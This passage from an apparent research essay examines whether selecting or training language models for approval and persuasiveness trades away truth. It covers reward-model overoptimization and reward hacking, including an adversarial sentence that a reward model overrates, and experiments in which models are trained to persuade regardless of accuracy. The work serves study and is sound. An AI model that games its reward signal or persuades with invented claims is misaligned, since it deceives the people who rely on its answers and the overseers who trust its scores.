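Training and best-of-n give similar results here. The threshold of 7 shifts the distribution about as far as best-of-10 but returns a third as many vivid, accurate answers, because scores of 7 and 8 count equally under it.

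Researchers long calculated the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. In the table, the formula would give 1.40 for best-of-10 and 3.62 for best-of-100. Its error can grow without limit because, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps rising with n. The formula is accurate when each output is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to repeat one, which is normal for long answers. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", it was already well above the true value at about 20 draws.

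Best-of-n also comes close to the most reward that any method can get for a given KL divergence. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied a variant that picks the number of draws at random from a Poisson distribution. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variant's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the ideal trained distribution's at the same average score. This supports Buck's suspicion that ideal training does not generally do more damage than selection. But scores are not always spread evenly, and a few extreme scores can make the methods give completely different results.

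### A million ordinary sentences and one adversarial one

Lawrence Chan gave an example of this in the comments on Buck's post. A model can produce a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If all the sentences are equally likely, the methods give these results:

| Method | Chance of the adversarial sentence | Average score of the ordinary sentences |
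|---|---|---|
| Score above 99 | 0.01% | 99.5 |
| Best of 100 | 0.01% | 99.0 |
| Best of a million | 63% | almost 100 |
| Training, β = 21,700 | 0.01% | 50.04 |
| Training, β = 7,235 | 50% | 50.1 |
| Training, β = 0.5 | almost 100% | 99.5 |

About 10,000 ordinary sentences score above 99, so conditioning on that threshold returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 samples. Best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the draws, which is rare with a hundred draws but has a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of happening with a million.

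No penalty strength works well in training. A penalty light enough to favour high-scoring ordinary sentences also lets training multiply the adversarial sentence's probability by an astronomical factor, while one heavy enough to prevent this leaves the ordinary sentences almost unchanged, with an average score near 50. Chan called it very tricky, if not impossible, to set the penalty correctly in such a case.

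The difference arises because conditioning and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, while the training formula also uses their size. Chan noted that clipping the scores would remove the problem. If developers cap every score at 100, training with β at 0.5 gives the adversarial sentence a probability of about 1 in 5,000 and still brings the ordinary average to 99.5.

The table shows the ideal result of training. A real training run could not reinforce the sentence if it never sampled it. But training also moves the model towards outputs it almost never produced before. Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning routinely finds outputs that would take more than 10¹³ draws from the base model, far more than anyone would use for best-of-n.

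A quantilizer is an agent that draws at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution, ranked by score. No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so with q at 1%, a rare disaster becomes at most a hundred times as likely. This limit holds no matter how badly the score overrates the disaster, but it doesn't help if the undesirable outputs were already common, as the invented hospital figure is.

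### Why harder selection stops buying truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) explained such failures in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the score is the goal plus independent noise. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for high noise, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the goal still rises with the score on average, as truthfulness does under selection in Marks's model, so regressional Goodhart alone makes selection less effective but not harmful.

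Causal Goodhart is the failure Dalrymple described, as when authors paid by the footnote add footnotes rather than scholarship.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relation between score and goal changes at the extremes. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so a reward model learns to prefer length. Hard selection then returns answers far longer than any the reward model learned from, and at that point extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues thought this was the main reason quality fell in their experiments.

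Persuasiveness could behave in the same way without any error in its measurement. Suppose half of a model's answers are accurate and half are invented. Accurate answers average 1 for persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of 1. Invented answers are less persuasive on average, at 0, but vary twice as much because the facts do not limit what they can contain. If both kinds follow normal distributions, conditioning on a minimum persuasiveness has these effects:

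| Minimum persuasiveness | Share of answers that pass | Share of those that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 63% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 6% |

Selecting mildly for persuasiveness improves accuracy because accurate answers are more persuasive on average. Accuracy soon falls as selection gets stronger, because the most persuasive answers are nearly all invented. By the time only one answer in eighty is kept, almost none of the remaining answers are accurate.

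KL-penalised training does worse than mild conditioning here. With β at about 2.1, it reaches the same average persuasiveness as conditioning with a threshold of 0.5, but only 53% of its answers are accurate, because it gives extra weight to the highest scores, which belong to invented answers. As Buck noted, which method does better depends on the joint distribution.

### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how much the shape of the error distribution matters. In the paper, the measured score is U = V + X, where V is what people want and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that very large errors are rare but not negligible. It is light-tailed if that chance falls at least as fast as an exponential, as it does for a normal distribution.

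Suppose an output is selected with a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value V and an error X, and V is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If X has the same distribution, 5 points of each is far likelier than 10 points of error, because each further point lowers the density by a larger factor. But if the density of X falls as 1/x⁴, the high score most likely comes from a single large error, and 10 points of error with no value is about 17,000 times as likely as 5 points of each.

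The table shows the average of V after conditioning on a minimum score, for two kinds of error that are independent of V and each have a variance of 3. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Minimum score | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.30 |
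| 30 | 7.53 | 0.10 |

With normal errors, more selection always raises the average of V, although high scores become extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, the average peaks and then falls back towards its starting value. Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average of V returns to its starting value. They call the second outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although it is no worse than not selecting at all.

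A KL penalty does not prevent a model from raising its average score while the average of V hardly changes, because the model can produce an output with an enormous score very rarely and otherwise behave as before. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, producing an error of a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average score by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Chan's adversarial sentence is a small version of the same problem. With light-tailed, independent errors, the average of V instead grows without limit as the penalty weight shrinks.

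Kwa and colleagues then checked the tails of some real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and the scores looked approximately normally distributed. A search for sequences with unusually high scores found none that scored high enough to justify the KL divergence needed to produce them. The search could not cover all possible sequences, but the evidence suggested that the tails were light.

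Quality fell under hard optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though the theorems rule this out when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues thought that the errors probably depend on quality, since whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer bad. The example of accurate and invented answers above shows that such dependence is enough to make selection fail. Both kinds of answer have light-tailed scores, but the spread of the scores depends on whether the answer is accurate.

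### Can the most approved answer also be the best?

Jenner objected that strong filtering could destroy correlations through extremal Goodhart. Dalrymple replied that this would happen only if no answer could be both the most approved and the most useful. He expected that some answers would be both, even though other equally approved answers would be useless. On a chart of usefulness against approval, the attainable answers would then form something close to a rectangle.

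He allowed one exception, for truths that people cannot be convinced of. He would accept answers that pretend these truths are false, because he expected such cases to be few enough to cope with while using AI to get through a period of acute danger. He would not have accepted such answers from a system that was to decide humanity's whole future.

Jenner was not persuaded, arguing that the simplest answer may look best to people, because raters are more confident when they can easily follow what they are judging, and that the simplest answer may tend to be false. People could still find the truth convincing, but they would find a false answer slightly more convincing. Filtering and training would then both fail, and it would hardly matter which was worse. Jenner agreed with Dalrymple that the problem might not arise if developers need only a good answer, not the most compelling one.

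Dalrymple and Jenner disagree about whether truth and approval conflict intrinsically at the extreme, and neither offered evidence about actual answers. But Dalrymple's rectangle would not be enough to make selection safe. In the example of accurate and invented answers, there is no intrinsic conflict, because accurate answers exist at every level of persuasiveness, yet 94% of the answers with persuasiveness above 4 are invented. If a selector uses only approval, its safety depends on how common true answers are among the most approved ones. Jenner's worry, if correct, is more serious, because even a selector that could identify true answers would have to give up some approval to get them.

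### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far a language model's outputs can be optimised against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised the outputs of GPT-3 models against the proxies.

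The gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at a hundred draws, the whole gain would be gone after about five million. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

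Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage. Reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak than best-of-n, but the two otherwise gave similar gold rewards at equal proxy scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. These results count against the strong form of Dalrymple's argument, since gold reward eventually fell under both methods. However, the gold reward was itself a model of human approval, so the experiment could not detect false answers that people approve of.

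*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method that moves the model by a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by more than σ√(2K). The number of human comparisons, M, sets a second ceiling, which grows only as the square root of log M. The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

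√min(log M, K).

Moving the model further than log M does not increase true reward and gives the model more chances to exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. The formula fitted well both for best-of-n and for a simulated version of ideal KL-penalised training. It also implies that adding data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on true reward by only about 40%.

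A reward model used to select persuasive answers can overestimate how persuasive an answer will be, and answers that do persuade people can be false. More data on what persuades people reduces only the first problem.

### Selecting more cautiously

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that as n grows, the average true quality of the selected output changes direction at most once. It can rise and then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, or fall and then rise, as accuracy does in the city charge example.

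Because the curve turns at most once, the best number of draws is fairly easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues built HedgeTune to find it, using a sample of outputs whose scores and true quality are known. For truthfulness, that would mean fact-checking a batch of answers first.

They also tested a softer form of best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every output is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A middle value still favours high scores but relies less on the single highest one, which is the most likely to be an overestimate.

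Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value, and designed a more pessimistic form of rejection sampling that does not get worse in this way. It penalises large increases in an output's probability more steeply than a KL penalty does, so a high score counts for less when the output was improbable to begin with. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of draws grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method levelled off.

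Every method of selection also has a proven worst-case limit. Suppose the best answer has probability p under the base distribution, and the reward model's typical error is ε. In the worst case, the selected answer falls short of the best one by at least ¼ × ε × √(1/p). This minimum shortfall is 1.8 times the typical error if the model gives the best answer once in 50 attempts, and 18 times if it gives it once in 5,000. Rare answers are therefore hard to recognise as well as slow to find, and errors in the score can do more damage when the best answer is rarer.

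Softening has had limited success outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time and separate scores for safety and task success. Moderate softening gave modestly better outcomes than always taking the highest-scoring action, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

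These methods reduce the harm from trusting a score too much, but they cannot supply information that the score lacks. In the example of accurate and invented answers, 63% of the answers selected by the best threshold are accurate. The best possible rule based on persuasiveness alone would return only answers with a persuasiveness near 1.3, where accurate answers are most common, and 30% of those would still be invented.

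## What theory says about audiences that know whether a speaker can lie

In the models so far, an output's persuasiveness depends only on its words. On that assumption there is a very short argument that truth and persuasion must conflict. Let M be all the messages a speaker could send, T the true ones among them, and R(m) the effect of message m on the audience. Since T is part of M,

highest R(m) in T ≤ highest R(m) in M.

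A speaker who may say anything can always choose the most persuasive true message, so restricting the speaker to true messages can lower persuasiveness but never raise it.

The argument treats R as fixed, so a message has the same effect whether or not the speaker was free to lie. But listeners often know something about a speaker's rules. A resident who knows that a chatbot can give only checked figures has reason to take its hospital figure seriously, but should give the same figure little weight if they know the chatbot will use any figure that persuades. The effect then depends on the speaker's policy as well as the message, so the inequality no longer follows.

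Economists model persuasion as a game between a speaker and a listener who has a decision to make. The listener knows what the speaker wants and what the rules allow, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In cheap talk, the speaker can say anything, true or false. In disclosure games, the speaker can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. In Bayesian persuasion, the speaker publicly chooses an investigation and must report its result.

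*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example that can be used to compare all three. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely.

### Talk that nobody can check

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can say anything, but has no way to prove the truth. The judge then convicts nobody. If some statement did lead to convictions, the prosecutor would make it in every case, whether or not the defendant was guilty. The statement would therefore leave the probability of guilt at 30%, and the judge would acquit.

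Cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT). An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing alone. When the speaker always wants the same one of two actions, as the prosecutor does, every equilibrium is uninformative.

A speaker can inform an audience when their interests partly overlap. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Suppose the best city charge for residents is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10, and an adviser who knows it always wants a charge £1 higher. The adviser would inflate an exact figure, so residents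 can trust only a statement that the best charge is above or below £3. They then choose the middle of the stated range, £6.50 or £1.50. If the best charge is exactly £3, the adviser wants £4, which is equally far from both, so the adviser never gains by naming the wrong range. An adviser who always wanted a charge £2.50 above the best one for residents could tell them nothing credible.

Even a seller who cares only about making a sale can sometimes be believed. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a buyer can buy one of two goods or neither. The seller says which good is better and has no reason to lie, since both sales earn the same amount. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a seller with even a slight preference for selling one good might recommend it whether or not it is better.

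### Facts the speaker can prove

In Grossman's and Milgrom's 1981 models of disclosure, the speaker must tell, as Kamenica and Gentzkow put it, "the truth but not necessarily the whole truth". Suppose the prosecutor always holds proof of guilt or of innocence and can either show it or stay silent. He shows every proof of guilt, so the judge takes silence to mean innocence. She convicts all the guilty defendants, 30% of the total, and none of the innocent ones.

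The prosecutor who cannot lie wins more convictions than the one who can, even though the one who can lie could say exactly the same words. But according to *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), in some games every equilibrium with verifiable facts is better for the speaker than every cheap-talk equilibrium, while in others every one is worse.

The prosecutor's silence reveals what he is hiding only because the judge knows that he has proof. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. A buyer who does not know what other charts exist cannot infer much from not seeing them.

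A speaker who cannot lie can still hide unfavorable evidence by staying silent, as the courtroom example shows with different numbers. Suppose 60% of defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts by default, and the prosecutor has proof of guilt or innocence in only a quarter of cases. He shows proof of guilt and hides proof of innocence. Out of 100 defendants, he is silent about 45 who are guilty, 30 who are innocent but whose innocence he cannot prove, and 10 whom he can prove innocent. Guilt is still 53% likely when he is silent, so the judge convicts everyone, including those 10. If he had proof in half of all cases, his silence would lower the probability of guilt to 43%, and the judge would acquit.

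### A truthful report of a chosen investigation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor starts out knowing no more than the judge. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose.

His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for some fraction x of innocent defendants. After a report of "guilty", the probability of guilt is

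0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x).

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. If the report is "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a fraction x of innocent ones, a defendant reported as guilty is at least 50% likely to be guilty as long as x is no more than 3/7. With x at exactly 3/7, the report is "guilty" for the guilty 30% and for another 30% who are innocent, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

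No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%, because the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty must average 30% across all reports, and each conviction requires a belief of at least 50% (0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6).

The table adds a naive judge who believes whatever a lying prosecutor says, since that is the case the set-inclusion argument describes.

| Rules | Defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
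|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable talk, judge knows it | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Prosecutor known to hold proof | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Chosen investigation, truthful report | 60% | 43% | 70% |
| Free to lie, judge believes everything | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The prosecutor gains a great deal from being credible to a judge who knows the rules. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a speaker who commits to an investigation in this way gains at least as much as in any other communication game, including cheap talk. They also showed that the speaker need not report everything. The same outcomes are possible if the listener knows which investigation took place and the speaker can send only verifiable messages about its result.

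The judge gains nothing from this credibility. Half of the people she convicts are innocent, and she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same rate she would get by acquitting everyone. She has correct beliefs throughout and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor gains only because the judge convicts once her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches a threshold. That belief is 0% after 40% of reports and 50% after the other 60%, so it still averages 30%, and no investigation could raise that average. Many experiments on language models measure persuasion as an average shift in opinion. Where opinion follows belief, a consistent shift towards whichever side the model argues suggests that people are not reasoning like this judge, or that they misjudge what evidence a one-sided speaker could find.

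*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested the three models on people within a single framework. The theory predicts that commitment makes speakers reveal more when listeners cannot verify what they say and less when listeners can, as when the prosecutor moves from full proof to a chosen investigation. Participants changed their behaviour in the predicted directions, but some speakers showed "commitment blindness", revealing too much when the information was verifiable and too little when it was not.

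### Language models in these games

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play both sides of the courtroom game, along with games about recommendation letters and police patrols. The prosecutor model presented existing evidence in ordinary prose instead of choosing an investigation. A search procedure repeatedly proposed new prompts for each side, such as instructions about tone, and tested them against the other side's prompts. To represent commitment, the researchers copied the key parts of the speaker's prompt into the listener's.

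The models came close to the theoretical solution in simplified versions of the games. The speaker reliably described guilty defendants as guilty and sometimes described innocent ones as guilty too. Li and colleagues count calling an innocent defendant guilty as lying, although in the original game it corresponds to a true report from a fallible test.

When the researchers removed the commitment information, the rate of lying hardly changed. This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that persuasion collapses once the judge has no reason to believe the prosecutor. Li and colleagues suggest that a speaker's need for a reputation may replace commitment when play is repeated. The judge model may also have kept acting on messages that a rational judge would ignore. But when the researchers fixed the speaker's policy to be either completely honest or uninformative, the listener models learned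 the best response in all three games.

In another version, the same listener could see the history of earlier rounds. The speaker was mostly honest at first, then lied more because lying was advantageous. Listeners began to retaliate against excessive lying, and the speaker settled at a relatively low rate. Of the three experiments described here, this one gives the clearest sign that a listener's memory can make honesty worthwhile.

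Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far speaker models could shift a listener model's stance on 475 contested claims. The listener reported its stance on a seven-point scale before and after the messages. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest speaker, moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning raised the three-round shift achieved by a much smaller speaker, Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The training rewarded shifts in the listener's stance, whether or not the messages were true.

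The choice of listener mattered more than the choice of speaker. With a single message, the untrained 3B model moved a Mistral listener by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. Cheng and You also asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and their judgements indicated that the listener's changes of mind were reasonable in direction and size. All the conversations were between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, the least persuadable of the three listeners, so their review does not cover Mistral's much larger shifts.

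*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops advance commitment and instead has the speaker describe its own honesty during the conversation. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that the seller is lying. The seller then describes the car and explains why the buyer should still accept. One version of the method spells out the calculation and another uses everyday language.

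When the researchers supplied the probabilities and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded model listeners in 98% of cases with the calculated version, compared with 58% for a simple baseline. When the models had to work out those values themselves, the calculated version succeeded in 87% of cases, the everyday version in 96% and the baseline in 84%.

In theory, none of this should work, because a seller's statement about how often the seller lies is itself cheap talk, and a seller who always lies could say the same thing. He and colleagues ran a further test that helps explain why it does. With listeners who had been told about Bayesian persuasion, correct calculations succeeded 80% of the time, incorrect ones 56%, and calculations with no bearing on the decision 75%. The listeners seem to have noticed some errors, but most of the correct calculations' advantage over incorrect ones came from looking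 mathematical. The researchers likewise attributed most of the effect to an appearance of authority.

People may respond to that appearance too. In blind comparisons, 25 AI researchers preferred the two Bayesian versions to the baselines 63% of the time. They said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when nobody fully checked them. However, they were rating messages, not making decisions with something at stake.

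The three experiments show that language models can choose strategically what to reveal, and that training can make small models better at persuading a simulated listener. But they are poor evidence about the value of being bound to tell the truth, because none of them compares speakers that can lie with speakers that can't when the listener knows which kind it faces. Several of the results also depend on listeners that are easier to persuade than the judge in the theory.

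### When listeners cannot tell who is speaking

Someone who reads a post from an anonymous account, or talks once to a customer service chatbot, may not know which model wrote the words or whether anything kept it truthful. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a listener in this position. The speaker announces a rule for reporting, but the rule binds the speaker only with some probability. Otherwise the speaker can send any message, and the listener cannot tell whether the rule was binding.

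Applied to the courtroom, this could mean many prosecutors who all announce the same kind of investigation, when only some of them have to report it truthfully. The others always report "guilty". The judge sees the report and knows the overall share of truth-bound prosecutors, but not which kind she faces. With the investigation that wins the most convictions overall, the results are these:

| Share who are truth-bound | Convictions won by truth-bound prosecutors | Convictions won by free prosecutors | Overall |
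|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | – | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 57% (4/7) | 30% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the share of truth-bound prosecutors falls, they have to use more revealing investigations to keep a report of "guilty" believable. At 4/7 they reveal everything, and below that the judge stops believing anyone. The required share is higher when the claim is less plausible to begin with. If only 10% of defendants were guilty, at least 8/9 of prosecutors would have to be truth-bound for persuasion to work.

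While the judge still trusts prosecutors, those who are free to lie do best. One more liar among many hardly changes what the judge believes, so each prosecutor can treat the judge's reactions as nearly fixed, and the set-inclusion argument applies to each individually. It fails for the group because if they all lie, none of them wins convictions. Developers whose models the public cannot tell apart would be in the same position. Each could gain by letting its own model lie, but doing so would weaken the trust they all rely on.

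Distrust sometimes helps the listener. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm. If the bank is certain to be independent, the leader chooses a vague report that leaves the firm's expected profit at 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

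A public record can partly replace commitment even when each listener meets the speaker only once. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a long-lived speaker who faces a series of such listeners. If they see every detail of the speaker's past accuracy, keeping the speaker honest often requires punishments along the way that lower the speaker's payoff. If they see only coarse summary statistics, like those common online, the speaker can avoid these losses and do as well as under Bayesian persuasion.

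Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider a weaker safeguard, in which outsiders can check only how often a speaker sends each message. This is enough to make the prosecutor credible. If he has to report "guilty" in exactly 60% of cases, he gains nothing by moving that report from one defendant to another, because he cares only about the number of convictions. It is not enough in their model of a market where sellers know more than buyers about quality, where a seller can credibly disclose nothing useful. Both kinds of record also require listeners to connect a message with its speaker, which an anonymous account prevents.

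Listeners can also be unsure how many attempts a speaker made before giving a true report. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs his investigation twice, with independent errors, and if either run returns "guilty", reports only that result. Then 67% of innocent defendants get at least one "guilty" result. A judge who doesn't know about the second run convicts 77% of all defendants. If she knows about it, she puts the probability of guilt at 39% after the same report and acquits. With ten secret runs, over 99% of innocent defendants would get at least one "guilty" result.

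Best-of-n selection raises the same problem, since a reader who sees one answer cannot tell whether it was the only one generated or the most persuasive of a thousand. Even if every claim had to be true, the developer could pick the answer whose facts most favour the desired conclusion.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, proved that hidden experiments can hurt the speaker as well. A speaker who would benefit from selective reporting can never do as well as a fully committed one if listeners are uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the speaker could run. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), however, shows that a speaker who privately chooses experiments and discloses only some of the verifiable results can still do as well as a fully committed one if the game meets a "punishing-action condition". Kamenica and Gentzkow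 note that medical journals address the problem more directly, by requiring researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone.

What participants know about the speaker therefore affects what an experiment on persuasion can measure. If researchers randomly assign people to a truthful model or one that is free to lie, without telling them which, both groups start with the same level of trust. The comparison can show how much less persuasive a model is when it must be truthful and people don't adjust their reactions to that constraint, but it leaves out whatever the model would gain from being known to be truthful.

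## The largest experiment: political conversations with 77,000 people

In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned which model each participant talked with and how it tried to persuade them. Participants knew from a consent form that they might talk with an AI. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its training and the selection of its replies. Changes that made the models more persuasive generally made them less accurate, but some results do not fit this pattern, and these exceptions help show where the trade-off comes from.

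### Measuring opinions and checking claims

The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In total, 42,357 people took part, and counting those who did so more than once gives the figure of 76,977 participants. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on three scales from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The 707 positions covered subjects such as health care, immigration and taxation, with a balance of liberal and conservative stances.

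The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across all conditions, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

GPT-4o picked out the checkable claims in the models' messages, and a version of it with web search rated their accuracy. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, and 81% did. Two professional fact-checkers checked 198 of the messages independently of the software. Their average claim counts correlated at 0.87 with the automated counts, and their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automated ratings.

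That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from one of the more accurate models, the version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. The check is therefore weaker evidence of how well the software rates models that make many false claims. Scores for the same model also varied between studies, with GPT-4.5's claims 70% accurate in the study that began in March 2025 and 81% accurate in the one that began in April. This makes comparisons within a single study safer than comparisons between studies.

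### Sending the most persuasive of a dozen replies

One condition in the experiment used best-of-n selection for persuasiveness. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o as the reward model, using 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the April study), and the program sent the one the reward model scored highest. In a seven-turn conversation with 12 candidates per turn, the reward model scored 84 replies. Its scores did not depend on whether a reply was true.

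The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. They applied both methods to Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, two open models from Meta whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. They used only the selection method on models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. The table shows how each method changed the results, and an asterisk marks changes that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

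| Method and models | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, Llama | +2.32* | +1.15* | −2.22* |
| Imitation, Llama | +0.26 | +0.42* | +4.89* |
| Selection, developer-trained, March | −0.08 | +0.11 | −1.20 |
| Selection, developer-trained, April | +0.80* | +0.32 | −0.30 |

For the Llama models, selection lowered accuracy by nearly one point for each point of persuasion it added. The small model's persuasive effect rose the most, by 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

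The gain was much smaller for the developer-trained models, at 0.63 points averaged across the two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above it. A model whose replies vary half as much therefore gains half as much from selection, even if the reward model judges them equally well. The researchers also drew all the candidates for a reply under the same persuasion strategy, and they expect that selecting across strategies would work better.

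The April result is not precise enough to show whether selection can make a well-trained model more persuasive without making it less accurate. At the rate seen in the Llama models, a gain of 0.80 points in persuasiveness would come with a loss of 0.77 points of accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1.08 points to a gain of 0.47, so it includes both that loss and no loss.

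Training the Llama models to imitate highly persuasive conversations made them more accurate but barely changed their persuasiveness. This is the opposite of what one would expect if truth and persuasion simply conflicted. Many of the example conversations probably came from GPT-4o, which made accurate claims more often than the Llama models did, so imitating it may have made their claims more accurate.

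The researchers also combined the two methods by selecting among replies from the models trained by imitation. This raised the persuasive effect from 5.9 to 9.1 points for the small Llama model and from 7.6 to 9.9 points for the large one. If the two methods' effects on accuracy add together, the share of accurate claims also rose by about 2.7 percentage points. In that case, a developer could make the original Llama models both more persuasive and more accurate.

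### More claims, and a smaller share of them accurate

Instructions also made a large difference. The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts, such as instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective one, the information prompt, was to provide plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic prompt.

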